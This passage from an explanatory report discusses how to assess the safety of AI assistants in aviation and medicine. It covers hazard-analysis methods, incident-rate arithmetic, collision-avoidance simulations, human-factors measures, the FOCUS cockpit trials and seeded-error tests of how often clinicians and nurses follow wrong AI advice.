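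The guidewords make a group consider deviations it might otherwise skip. But the group looks at one deviation at a time, so it can overlook harm that occurs only when two small deviations happen together. Its estimates of likelihood are also rough. The result depends on who takes part, and a group without a data scientist may find few of the ways training data can cause the assistant to make errors.

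In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by listing the ways each component can fail. They then trace the effects on the rest of the system and rank the failures, often by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For the dose adviser, they might list a server stopping and a data link corrupting a number.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits parts that break. Stroeve and colleagues trace it to assurance schemes for physical components and consider it limited for software, AI and human factors. A model that proposes a bad dose for an unusual patient is applying what it learned, so no part has broken. Analysts can add "wrong dose" to the list of failure modes, but FMEA does little to help them work out when this will happen or whether the doctor will notice.

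### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is serious harm to a patient, and the hazard is a dose that is unsafe for the patient's present condition.
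2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the process, through which actions and with what feedback. The assistant advises the doctor, the doctor prescribes and the nurse gives the drug. Blood tests and observations provide the feedback.
3. For each action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
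4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, including what the person taking it believed at the time.

The doctor's approval of a proposed dose is unsafe if the patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the blood test that the assistant used, because the drug then builds up in the body. Analysts who ask how this could happen might arrive at this scenario. A morning test shows normal kidneys, and an afternoon test shows that they are failing. The laboratory system sends results to the assistant only overnight, so the assistant calculates the correct dose for the morning's result. The dose is labelled "adjusted for kidney function", so the doctor assumes that it takes the latest test into account and approves the dose.

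Every component in this scenario met its specification, so an FMEA would have no failure to list. The HAZOP table doesn't contain the scenario either, because the assistant displayed the dose its designers intended. A thorough HAZOP group could still find it by applying the guideword "later" to the flow of laboratory results. STPA analysts are more likely to find it, because at every action they have to ask what the doctor believes about the patient and where that belief comes from. But the HAZOP guideword "more" led directly to the mix-up of pounds and kilograms, which STPA analysts would reach only in the fourth step.

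STPA gives no probabilities, and it depends on a good diagram. If analysts leave out the relative who brings the patient's usual pills from home, they will miss the double dose. Ordinary STPA also examines each controller's actions separately. Neogi and colleagues describe an extension from MIT, STPA-Teaming, in which analysts look for unsafe combinations, such as gaps and overlaps in authority. On the ward, the doctor may approve a dose quickly, expecting the pharmacist to check it, and the pharmacist may then pass it because the doctor approved it.

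### Finding failures while the design is still on paper

Designers can address a failure most cheaply before they have built anything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for this stage. Analysts draw the work of the person and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark each point where information passes between them. At each point, they adapt a list of general failures to the application and trace the causes and effects of each failure.

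Analysts ask how accurate, biased and uncertain the machine's output is, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in the input can greatly change the output, and how performance declines near the edge of the intended conditions. They also ask whether operators will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented assistant that advises controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. The idea came from a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure they consider is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time, perhaps because the data are unusual or the sequence keeps changing. If this happens repeatedly, controllers may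 stop reading the recommendations or accept them without understanding them. A designer who anticipates this can make the sequence more stable before anyone builds the display. The method is promising, but Larwood and colleagues do not compare it with HAZOP or STPA, so it is unclear whether it finds failures that those methods miss.

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that no method can show, before a system enters service, that analysts have found every dangerous failure. Siddique adds that, given the same system, five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes.

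Some engineers now have language models draft these analyses. In one study that Siddique cites, only 19 to 37 per cent of the HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. In another, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT proposed for STPA. Those rates come from older models and are probably out of date. Siddique's main concern, which would apply even to a better model, is that engineers who start from a draft may spend their time checking its contents and too little time looking for omissions. Siddique proposes that engineers complete their own analysis before they see the AI's. The argument rests on a theoretical model and on research in other fields, not on an experiment with safety engineers.

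### From a scenario to an incident rate

Once analysts have found a dangerous scenario, they need to estimate how often it will happen. The simplest estimate multiplies three probabilities. Suppose that an assistant's advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, that the operator misses 20 per cent of the wrong advice, and that 5 per cent of the misses cause an incident (all invented figures). Then:

1/1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 1/100,000

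One incident occurs per 100,000 advisories. If operators come to rely on the assistant and miss 60 per cent of its errors, the rate triples to three per 100,000. To bring it back to one per 100,000, developers would have to cut the assistant's errors to one in 3,000 advisories.

Multiplying average probabilities can underestimate incidents if the probabilities rise together. Suppose that half of the wrong advice comes at quiet times, when operators miss 20 per cent of it and 5 per cent of the misses cause an incident, as before. The other half comes at busy times, when the figures are 60 and 15 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 40 and 10 per cent, gives four incidents per 100,000 advisories. Calculating each half separately gives 0.5 at quiet times and 4.5 at busy times, a total of five. An assessor who had tested operators only at quiet times would have predicted one.

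### How little a perfect test score proves

Testing can show only that a failure rate is below some fairly high limit. The calculation that called for 29 crews in the go-around test applies generally. After *n* independent trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that incidents occur in no more than one in 100,000 advisories, an assessor would need about 300,000 advisories without an incident.

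Splitting the incident rate into factors is useful in practice because the factors can be measured separately. Developers can measure the error rate on thousands of stored cases, and researchers can measure the miss rate by giving operators wrong advice in a simulator. But operators are scarce, and estimates from small groups are very uncertain. The table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for small tests.

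| Operators tested, all of whom catch the error | Highest miss rate that the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Eight successes out of eight do not show that the miss rate is below the 20 per cent in the example. Giving the same eight operators ten errors each would not produce 80 independent trials, because an operator who is careful with one error tends to be careful with the others.

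### Simulating the whole operation

A computer model can run far more trials than a simulator that needs people to take part. In an agent-based model, each participant, such as an aircraft, a sensor, an assistant or a pilot, reacts to the others by its own rules. In a Monte Carlo simulation, analysts run the model many times with random values for factors that vary, such as sensor errors and reaction times, and count the accidents. If they model busy periods properly, the simulation accounts for how errors, misses and harm rise together.

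Airborne collision avoidance is a well-developed example. Regulators require airliners to carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, looks up its advice in a large table, which its designers computed by optimising over a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond.

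*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) compared TCAS II, which is now in use, with a development version of ACAS Xa on eight sets of 50,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In four of the sets, every encounter would have ended in a near collision (passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) without any advice. Stroeve ran each encounter 20 times with different random errors and responses, for a million runs per set. The table shows how many near collisions remained per 10,000 encounters in the easiest and hardest of those four sets.

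| Response of the crews | Straight flight, TCAS II | Straight flight, ACAS Xa | Turns and changes of climb or descent, TCAS II | Turns and changes of climb or descent, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond in the standard way | 0.01 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| One crew never responds | 48 | 22 | 333 | 398 |
| Each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring all advice | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |
| Each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advice but usually follows later advice | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |

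The crews' responses mattered far more than the choice of advisory system. In the hardest encounters, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa prevented five near collisions per 10,000 encounters when every crew responded, while one unresponsive crew added about 300 or more with either system. When every crew responded, ACAS Xa had no near collisions in a million runs, so by the 3/*n* rule its true rate could be as high as three in a million.

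The study also showed that an older method can underestimate the risk. Analysts used to simulate encounters in which both crews respond and encounters in which one crew does not, and then take a weighted average. For straight flight with TCAS II and a 10 per cent chance of no response, this gives about five near collisions per 10,000 encounters, while Stroeve's simulation gave 111. Most of the difference arises because the average leaves out the 1 per cent of encounters in which neither crew responds.

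Small sensor errors also had large effects. In one encounter, slightly different errors led TCAS II to give opposite advice to the only crew that was responding. The aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in another. In encounters where aircraft changed their climb or descent but did not turn, sensor errors increased near collisions by about 70 per cent for TCAS II and 120 per cent for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that the designers of ACAS Xa may not have consistently included such errors when they optimised it. Learning assurance should catch this sort of weakness in the component, but here only a simulation that included pilots and sensors revealed it.

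Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is better, because the encounters did not represent the traffic of any real airspace. Official validation studies use more realistic encounters. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) used simulated European encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, far more than flight tests could cover. Radar data provide a firm basis for modelling how aircraft move in such encounters, and one American model drew on 5.8 million recorded encounters.

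Modellers know much less about what pilots will do. Stroeve collected several estimates. In European radar data, pilots did not follow the first advice, or did the opposite, in 10 per cent of cases. A survey of pilots suggested that they fail to follow about 11 per cent of advisories. In radar data from around 20 large American airports, pilots did not follow 38 per cent of instructions to climb or descend. If each crew ignored all advice at these rates, independently of the other, neither would respond in 1 per cent of encounters at the lowest estimate and about 14 per cent at the highest. These estimates are for a system that pilots have used for decades. A new assistant has no such records, so the modeller has to get the figures from experiments with people.

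## Human performance: what is measured and required

An experiment may show that pilots miss one wrong recommendation in five, but designers who want to lower that number also need to know the cause. The pilots may have been too busy to check, lost track of the aircraft's speed, trusted the assistant too much, or misread its explanation. Each cause has its own remedy, so human factors specialists define and measure each one separately.

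### The constructs and their instruments

Workload is the demand of a task relative to the capacity of the person doing it. Specialists distinguish it from task load, the amount of work itself. Ten aircraft on the radio are the same task load for a trainee and a veteran controller, but a heavier workload for the trainee. Too little work is also a problem, because attention drifts. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, expects AI assistants to bring more quiet periods followed by intense ones, especially if the assistant suddenly stops working.

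Situation awareness, in Mica Endsley's widely used definition, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Vigilance is a more general state of alertness. An alert controller may still not realise that a fast jet is catching up with the propeller aircraft ahead of it.

Reliance is what the operator does, and it can differ from trust. For example, a pilot who doubts the assistant's advice but has no time to check it may follow it anyway. A questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration also depends on how reliable the assistant is.

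Complacency and automation bias are distinct from overreliance, though either can lead to it. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes complacency as monitoring a system too rarely, with a visible consequence such as noticing a fault late. Automation bias means using the system's suggestion instead of seeking out and analysing the information. A complacent pilot will show no overreliance if the assistant gives good advice all day. A conscientious pilot may check a piece of wrong advice and still accept it.

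People may find an explanation clear without understanding it. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite an experiment in which the simplest explanations, in natural language, scored highest for perceived explainability. Participants trusted an AI more when they found it explainable, whatever kind of explanation it gave, but they performed only slightly better with it. A clear explanation may also not reflect how the system reached its output.

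Loss of skill is the decline of an ability the operator once had. Pilots who train with an assistant from the start may never acquire the ability. Kirwan points out that they would also lack unassisted experience to compare the assistant's advice with.

The table lists a common way of measuring each construct.

| Construct | Instrument | What it records | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload over a whole task | NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire | Ratings of mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and the person's own performance | People usually answer afterwards, from memory, so a short peak can disappear into a moderate score |
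| Workload from moment to moment | Sensors for heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity | Bodily signals during the task | Fright or physical effort can produce similar signals |
| Situation awareness | Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | Answers to questions about the present and near future, while the simulation is frozen and the displays are blank | The freezes interrupt the work, and the questions partly test memory |
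| Trust | A rating scale, such as the 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 | Agreement with statements about the system | It records an attitude, which may not match behaviour |
| Complacency | Eye tracking | How often and how long the operator looks at the underlying data | People can look at a display without taking it in |
| Overreliance | Seeded-error test | The share of wrong advice that people follow | Participants who meet several errors begin to expect them |
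| Understanding of explanations | Prediction task | Whether the operator can foresee the assistant's advice in a new case | An expert may guess the advice from knowledge of the job |
| Loss of skill | Repeated trials without the assistant | Unassisted performance before and after a long period of use | The study takes months, and each trial gives some practice |

Measuring calibration takes more than counting how much advice a person accepts. In an invented example, an assistant is right nine times in ten. One controller accepts 95 per cent of its right proposals and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. A second accepts 80 per cent of the right proposals and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The first controller hardly distinguishes good advice from bad, while the second does so much better but rejects a fifth of the good advice. Judged by overall acceptance alone, the first would seem the better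 match for a 90 per cent reliable assistant, because the first accepts 94.5 per cent of all proposals and the second accepts 75 per cent.

### A simulation with startled pilots

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, real operators work with the system in a realistic setting, and their actions change what happens next. Researchers can add an unexpected event to a flight, pause the simulation to ask questions, and repeat the event with the next crew. HAIKU used this method for FOCUS, its assistant for startled pilots. A startle can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. No airline flies its airliners with a single pilot today, but a pilot flying alone would have no colleague to take over.

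*FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial. The prototype had two functions. To calm the pilot, it brightened and dimmed green cockpit lighting in a ten-second cycle to guide breathing, while a wristband pulsed 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat. To restore situation awareness, it tracked the pilot's gaze and drew a box around any flight parameter, such as speed or altitude, that the pilot had neglected for too long. The box changed from a caution to a warning if the pilot still didn't look at the parameter, and was meant to vanish once the pilot did. The designers had not yet built the planned third function, startle detection, so the experimenters performed it themselves.

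Five male professional pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator. Four were qualified to fly the A320 and one a Boeing aircraft. After about 20 minutes of training, each flew an approach alone, without knowing that lightning would strike. The strike came with a loud bang and a bright flash, and electrical faults disconnected the automation. Three of the pilots also flew a take-off in which cargo broke loose and the nose pitched up sharply. The researchers ran out of time to test the other two in this scenario. They recorded the pilots' heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity, filmed their faces, gave them questionnaires, and interviewed them at the end.

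The lightning startled and surprised the pilots, as intended. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 on average and their surprise at 7.6. The cargo shift scored only 3.7 for startle and 5.0 for surprise. Pilots found the boxes useful, especially when the autopilot failed, and gave that function 3.85 out of 5. One pilot did not notice a change in speed until the assistant pointed it out.

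The calming function did less well. Pilots dealing with failed automation found it hard to attend to their breathing, and none noticed the wristband or found the display of their own heart rate useful. The eye tracker also repeatedly failed to register glances at the heading and at the aircraft's deviation from the runway centreline, so red boxes stayed on the screen while pilots were looking at them. As the boxes accumulated, pilots became unsure where to look first. They welcomed the assistant overall but doubted that it would limit the harmful effects of startle.

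The trial could not settle that doubt. Duchevet and colleagues report no flights without the assistant for comparison, and they consider five pilots too few for statistics. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews a trial of another cockpit assistant, HARVIS, in which seven professional pilots flew approaches with and without its advice on when to go around. They made significantly more accurate and timely decisions with the advice, but their overall workload did not fall significantly.

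Causse and colleagues also describe FETA, which prompts pilots to check an instrument they have neglected. In a trial with five pilots, it drew their eyes to the right instruments, but measuring gaze alone would have missed its mixed effects on workload and performance. In simpler scenarios, it slightly increased the pilots' workload and their deviations from the correct speed. In demanding ones, it tended to improve heading accuracy and situation awareness.

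### The HAIQU requirements

HAIKU also produced HAIQU, a questionnaire for design teams that turns knowledge about human performance into requirements. Kirwan (2025) counts 165 requirements in eight areas, and 51 of these requirements overlap with EASA's guidance. Each requirement is a question, and the team needs evidence to justify its answer. The table shows when each area becomes most important.

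| Area | What the reviewers examine | Main technology readiness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Whether users take part in design and hazard analysis | All, from 1 |
| Roles and responsibilities | Who is in charge, how people and the AI divide the tasks, and whether the human job remains worthwhile | From 1–2 |
| Sense-making | Situation awareness, trustworthy information, explanations and emergencies | In outline at 1–2, in detail at 3–4 |
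| Communication | Dialogue, speech and gestures | From 3–4 |
| Teamworking | Whether the whole team shares one picture, and whether enough skilled people remain if the AI fails | From 3–4 |
| Errors and failure management | How people detect AI errors and recover from them | 5–6 |
| Competencies and training | New skills and how to teach them | 7–9 |
| Organisational readiness | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and well-being | 7–9 |

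A team with an early prototype can therefore mark whole areas "to be decided" and return to them later. The AI level narrows the list further, partly because some questions apply only under certain conditions. For example, "If human-AI negotiation is possible, does the human make the final call?" applies to a Level 2B assistant, which can negotiate, but not to a Level 1A display. Questions such as "Has the human seen examples of AI incorrect information/advice in simulation training?" apply to almost any assistant that gives advice. Kirwan expects teams to use judgement in selecting questions, as there is no mechanical rule.

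*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a review works, using an earlier version with 160 questions. A human factors specialist leads the review with the designer, an AI developer, and at least one operator who has tried a simulation or mock-up. For each requirement, the design has to change unless they decide that it satisfies the requirement, that the requirement is irrelevant, or that it is too early to judge. The reviewers also diagram what the person and the AI each do and work out at each moment, which can reveal where the two lose coordination.

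### What the review changed in FOCUS

The FOCUS team reviewed the requirements before its second simulation and identified 27 issues to consider. Several requirements were already met. Pilots had helped design the assistant, they could switch it on and off, and those who had flown with it took part in a HAZOP. However, pilots could not change the assistant's parameters to explore another course of action, and many of the questions on training and organisation could not yet be answered.

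In response to the review, the team refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on, and measured workload. As pilots in the first trial had suggested, the team added spoken prompts such as "vertical speed!" to back up the boxes. It also considered how the assistant might interfere with other alarms, and how pilots could keep an overview of the emergency while concentrating on one instrument after another.

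Some of the published "yes" answers are weakly supported. The team answered yes to "Can the human detect errors by the AI and intercede accordingly?" because pilots had noticed when something was incorrect, but the answer doesn't include a count of the errors they missed. The team also answered yes to a combined question about whether users avoid trusting the AI too much and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. According to the accompanying note, nobody had taught them this, and they did not trust the AI too much because they knew the assistants were prototypes. That reason would no longer apply once an assistant had entered service.

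Twelve pilots took part in the second simulation. Kirwan reports that in both simulations FOCUS helped startled pilots regain situation awareness and control quickly, but gives no recovery times or comparison with unassisted pilots. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), a separate study of automatic detection, reports a mean accuracy of 85.7 per cent for the best method of telling the two apart. An assistant that ran throughout a flight would also have to avoid activating during the many hours without startle or surprise.

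Work on testing AI for the US Air Force puts more emphasis on repeated measurement than HAIQU does. In Stroeve and colleagues' summary, developers should define measures of performance and effectiveness during design, including users' trust and whether the evidence justifies their confidence. Testers should then use these measures throughout testing and after the system enters service. A HAIQU answer is quicker to obtain and often points to something a designer can change, but a "yes" cannot show whether trust has become better calibrated over a year. Kirwan does call for monitoring in service, particularly during the first six to twelve months.

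### Fitting explanations to the time available

Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues describe a scheme by Chen and colleagues that divides an assistant's explanations into three levels. The first covers the assistant's present state, goals and proposed action, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its forecast of success or failure and the uncertainty in that forecast. Two experiments compared the first level alone, the first two together, and all three. More information did not necessarily lead to better results.

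One reason may be that people often lack the time to use it. HAIKU's three assistants for pilots and controllers gave very different amounts of explanation:

| Assistant | Time for the decision | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| FOCUS, for startled pilots | Seconds | A summary on a tablet beside the pilot |
| Runway sequencing assistant, for controllers | A short period before a proposed change takes effect | One line giving the reason |
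| COMBI, for crews that must divert to another airport | Minutes | Icons showing which factors counted most, with more detail on request |

The tablet was of little use to the startled pilots, who reported that they did not look at it during the emergency. One line was usually enough for the controllers. COMBI's crews have more time because the assistant saves them so much. Finding a suitable airport can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, while COMBI offers up to three in less than a minute. The crew can then ask why it chose them and change its priorities, for example by giving more weight to passengers' onward connections. Its designers kept this division of work open to change. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024) treat the pilots as part of the system they are designing and use early simulations to try out different roles for them.

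For emergencies, Duchevet and colleagues suggest moving much of the explanation to training and post-flight debriefings, so that pilots already know why a box appears and do not have to read about it while the aircraft is out of control. But the researchers also warn that pilots who have come to trust the assistant firmly in training might rely on it completely in an emergency, when they are least able to notice that it is wrong. A short explanation in the cockpit cannot remove that danger if nobody has time to read it, so designers also need to test whether pilots can recognise a misplaced cue at a glance.

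### Whether small trials measure more than liking

One objection is that questionnaires and a handful of expert volunteers mostly show whether people like an assistant. The FOCUS trial gives this objection some support, since the pilots welcomed the assistant but doubted that it would help with startle. The evidence for HAIQU is open to the same objection. Kirwan reports that design teams found the reviews useful and changed their designs, but does not compare them with teams that worked without the questionnaire.

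Yet the most useful findings from the first FOCUS trial had little to do with liking. The eye tracker failed to register glances, the wristband went unnoticed, and nobody read the tablet. A few pilots are enough to expose faults as common as these. If a fault affects a share *p* of pilots, the chance that at least one of *n* pilots will encounter it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A trial with five pilots has a 92 per cent chance of exposing a fault that affects 40 per cent of pilots, but only a 41 per cent chance of exposing one that affects 10 per cent. Using twelve pilots raises the latter chance to 72 per cent. These figures hold only if the researchers recognise the fault when it occurs, which is one reason to film the pilots and interview them afterwards.

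The work also takes little time. A HAIQU review typically takes a day with the design team, and Kirwan and colleagues put each of their analyses at one to five days plus preparation. Kirwan argues that the way people and the AI interact is settled at technology levels 3 to 6. If designers discover a poor fit after that, almost the only remedy left is training, which doesn't work well.

Researchers can make small trials more informative by recording what pilots do as well as what they say. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, published by CORDIS, describes a simulator trial in JARVIS, another European project. The researchers recorded the strategic decisions pilots made with a digital assistant, studied workload and situation awareness, and asked the pilots about their trust in the system. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial.

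A small trial cannot show that a failure is rare. Even if all twelve pilots in a trial reject a wrong recommendation, the miss rate could be as high as 22 per cent. A HAIQU review and a first simulation can justify changing a display or dropping a wristband, but an assessor who needs a miss rate for a safety calculation must test many more people and deliberately give them wrong advice.

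## Testing people with correct and incorrect advice

To learn how often people miss wrong advice, researchers have to include wrong advice in the test. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University, who study how people work with machines, argue that before anyone uses an AI tool in safety-critical work, people and the tool should be tested together on cases the AI handles well, cases it handles badly, and cases in between. They call this method Joint Activity Testing.

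### The argument for joint tests

One premise of this testing is that advice changes how people judge a case. If so, separate tests of the person and the AI can't establish how well they perform together. Professionals may weigh advice against their own judgement, and a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, offers some evidence that they do. A classifier could barely tell whether physicians' notes came from consultations with or without the chatbot's help. These physicians were apparently not copying the chatbot, but we can't tell from this comparison what they would do with a misleading suggestion. Morey and colleagues write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

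Another premise is that averages hide the cases that matter most, since a tool may help a little in most cases and do great harm in a few. Assessors can weigh the good cases against the bad only if they have measured each kind separately. They also have to consider how often the AI fails, because a test with many failures can make a tool that helps on average look dangerous.

Morey and colleagues also assume that every AI will fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so fixing the faults found in testing is not enough and people must be able to recover from new ones. They concede that joint tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI, and a developer might prefer to spend the money on a better model. Also, if nobody can foresee the failures, the misleading cases in a test may not resemble them, so assessors have to assume that people who recover from one kind of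 error will recover from another.

### Nurses judging patients at risk

The largest of these joint tests appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each judged ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants rated their concern from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to emergencies and low ratings to other patients. They worked under four conditions:

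- no help from the AI
- a prediction, shown as a red bar, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants were 53 to 67 per cent better at telling emergencies from other patients than without the AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that without the AI they rated emergencies three points higher on average than other patients. A 60 per cent gain would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent loss would close it, and a 120 per cent loss would mean that they worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

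Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, although they were meant to help people check it. Performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations without a prediction helped less when the AI was right and did less harm when it was wrong.

Participants working alone easily judged some cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they misjudged those same cases once they saw a misleading prediction. This happened even though the algorithm and the participants each did better on different cases, which suggests that they should do well together. Because participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI had changed how participants thought about the patient, and that laziness did not cause the errors.

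The experiment has limits. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff respond, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. A nurse on a ward can walk over to the patient or ask a colleague. The largest losses come from the most misleading predictions, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake.

### Two rates and a break-even point

A team's accuracy depends on how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, and a joint test measures both rates. Training that makes people more suspicious may reduce the first rate but increase the second.

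Assessors also need to know how well people do without the AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as trusting AI advice when one would have made a better decision without it.

Suppose that people are correct in 95 per cent of cases when the advice is right, in 40 per cent when it is wrong, and in 85 per cent when they have no advice. In other words, they reject 5 per cent of the right advice and, if all their other mistakes come from the AI, follow 60 per cent of the wrong advice. With *a* again as the share of advice that is right, the team's accuracy is

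0.95*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*) = 0.40 + 0.55*a*

This exceeds 0.85 only if *a* is greater than 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. Correct advice raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points and incorrect advice lowers it by 45, so the assistant has to be right more than 4.5 times as often as it is wrong.

| Share of advice that is right | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
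| 70% | 85% | 70% | 78.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% | 92.3% |

With these figures, the person and the AI together do better than either alone only when the AI's advice is right about 82 to 89 per cent of the time. Above that range, the AI would do better without the person, at least if every error counts the same.

The calculation assumes that people find the cases the AI gets wrong as hard as the cases it gets right, but in the nursing experiment the algorithm failed on some cases that people found easy. If unaided people got 95 per cent of the AI's failed cases right, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by 55 percentage points and the break-even point would rise to about 85 per cent. If the AI mostly failed on hard cases, and unaided people got only 60 per cent of those right, the break-even point would fall to about 67 per cent. The break-even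 point also depends on how much harm the mistakes do. In the original example, if mistakes caused by wrong advice did three times as much harm as the mistakes that right advice prevents, the advice would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time.

### Seeded errors in medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 seeded-error test in Pakistan, in which some of the advice was deliberately wrong. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

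Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent in the group given sound advice and 73.3 per cent in the group given advice that included errors. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it put the right diagnosis first in only about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be larger still, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

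Even after training, these physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial did not measure unaided accuracy, which is needed to calculate a break-even point.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested whether a different display could help. In it, 72 physicians worked on six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, and everyone received three flawed recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined the verdicts of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rate of following wrong advice therefore depends partly on the assistant's design. Such a rating will be least useful where all the models make the same mistake,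 because it will then show green for wrong advice.

### Whether seeded errors make people too alert

Half of the recommendations in the flawed sets were wrong. An assistant in real use might be wrong once in a hundred cases, and its users might go for days without seeing an error. Critics can therefore object that planted errors make people unnaturally suspicious, so they catch more mistakes in a test than they would at work.

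A test full of errors will tend to underestimate how often people follow wrong advice at work, where errors are rarer. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around supposed targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. When the AI performed poorly, people who realised this searched more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed. People who miss frequent errors in a test are therefore unlikely to catch rare ones at work, and even those who do well in the test may catch fewer errors at work.

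Being suspicious may not be enough to find an error either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not detect the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Researchers can reduce the distortion by hiding a few test cases among a lot of ordinary work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a study that did this without AI. The researchers slipped test mammograms into the daily work of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The practice missed a larger share of the cancers than radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancer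 was common. Assessors could hide wrong advice in a normal shift in the same way, as long as someone was ready to stop it before it reached a patient.

Hunter and colleagues want organisations to make such tests, which they call reliance drills, a standard part of managing risk. Staff who know about the drills may well pay more attention. If the drills continue for as long as the assistant is in use, that extra attention is a benefit and no longer distorts the result.

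People in an experiment may also be less careful than usual, because no patient will suffer if they accept bad advice. Researchers need evidence from real work to find out which effect is stronger.

### Breast screening in Sweden

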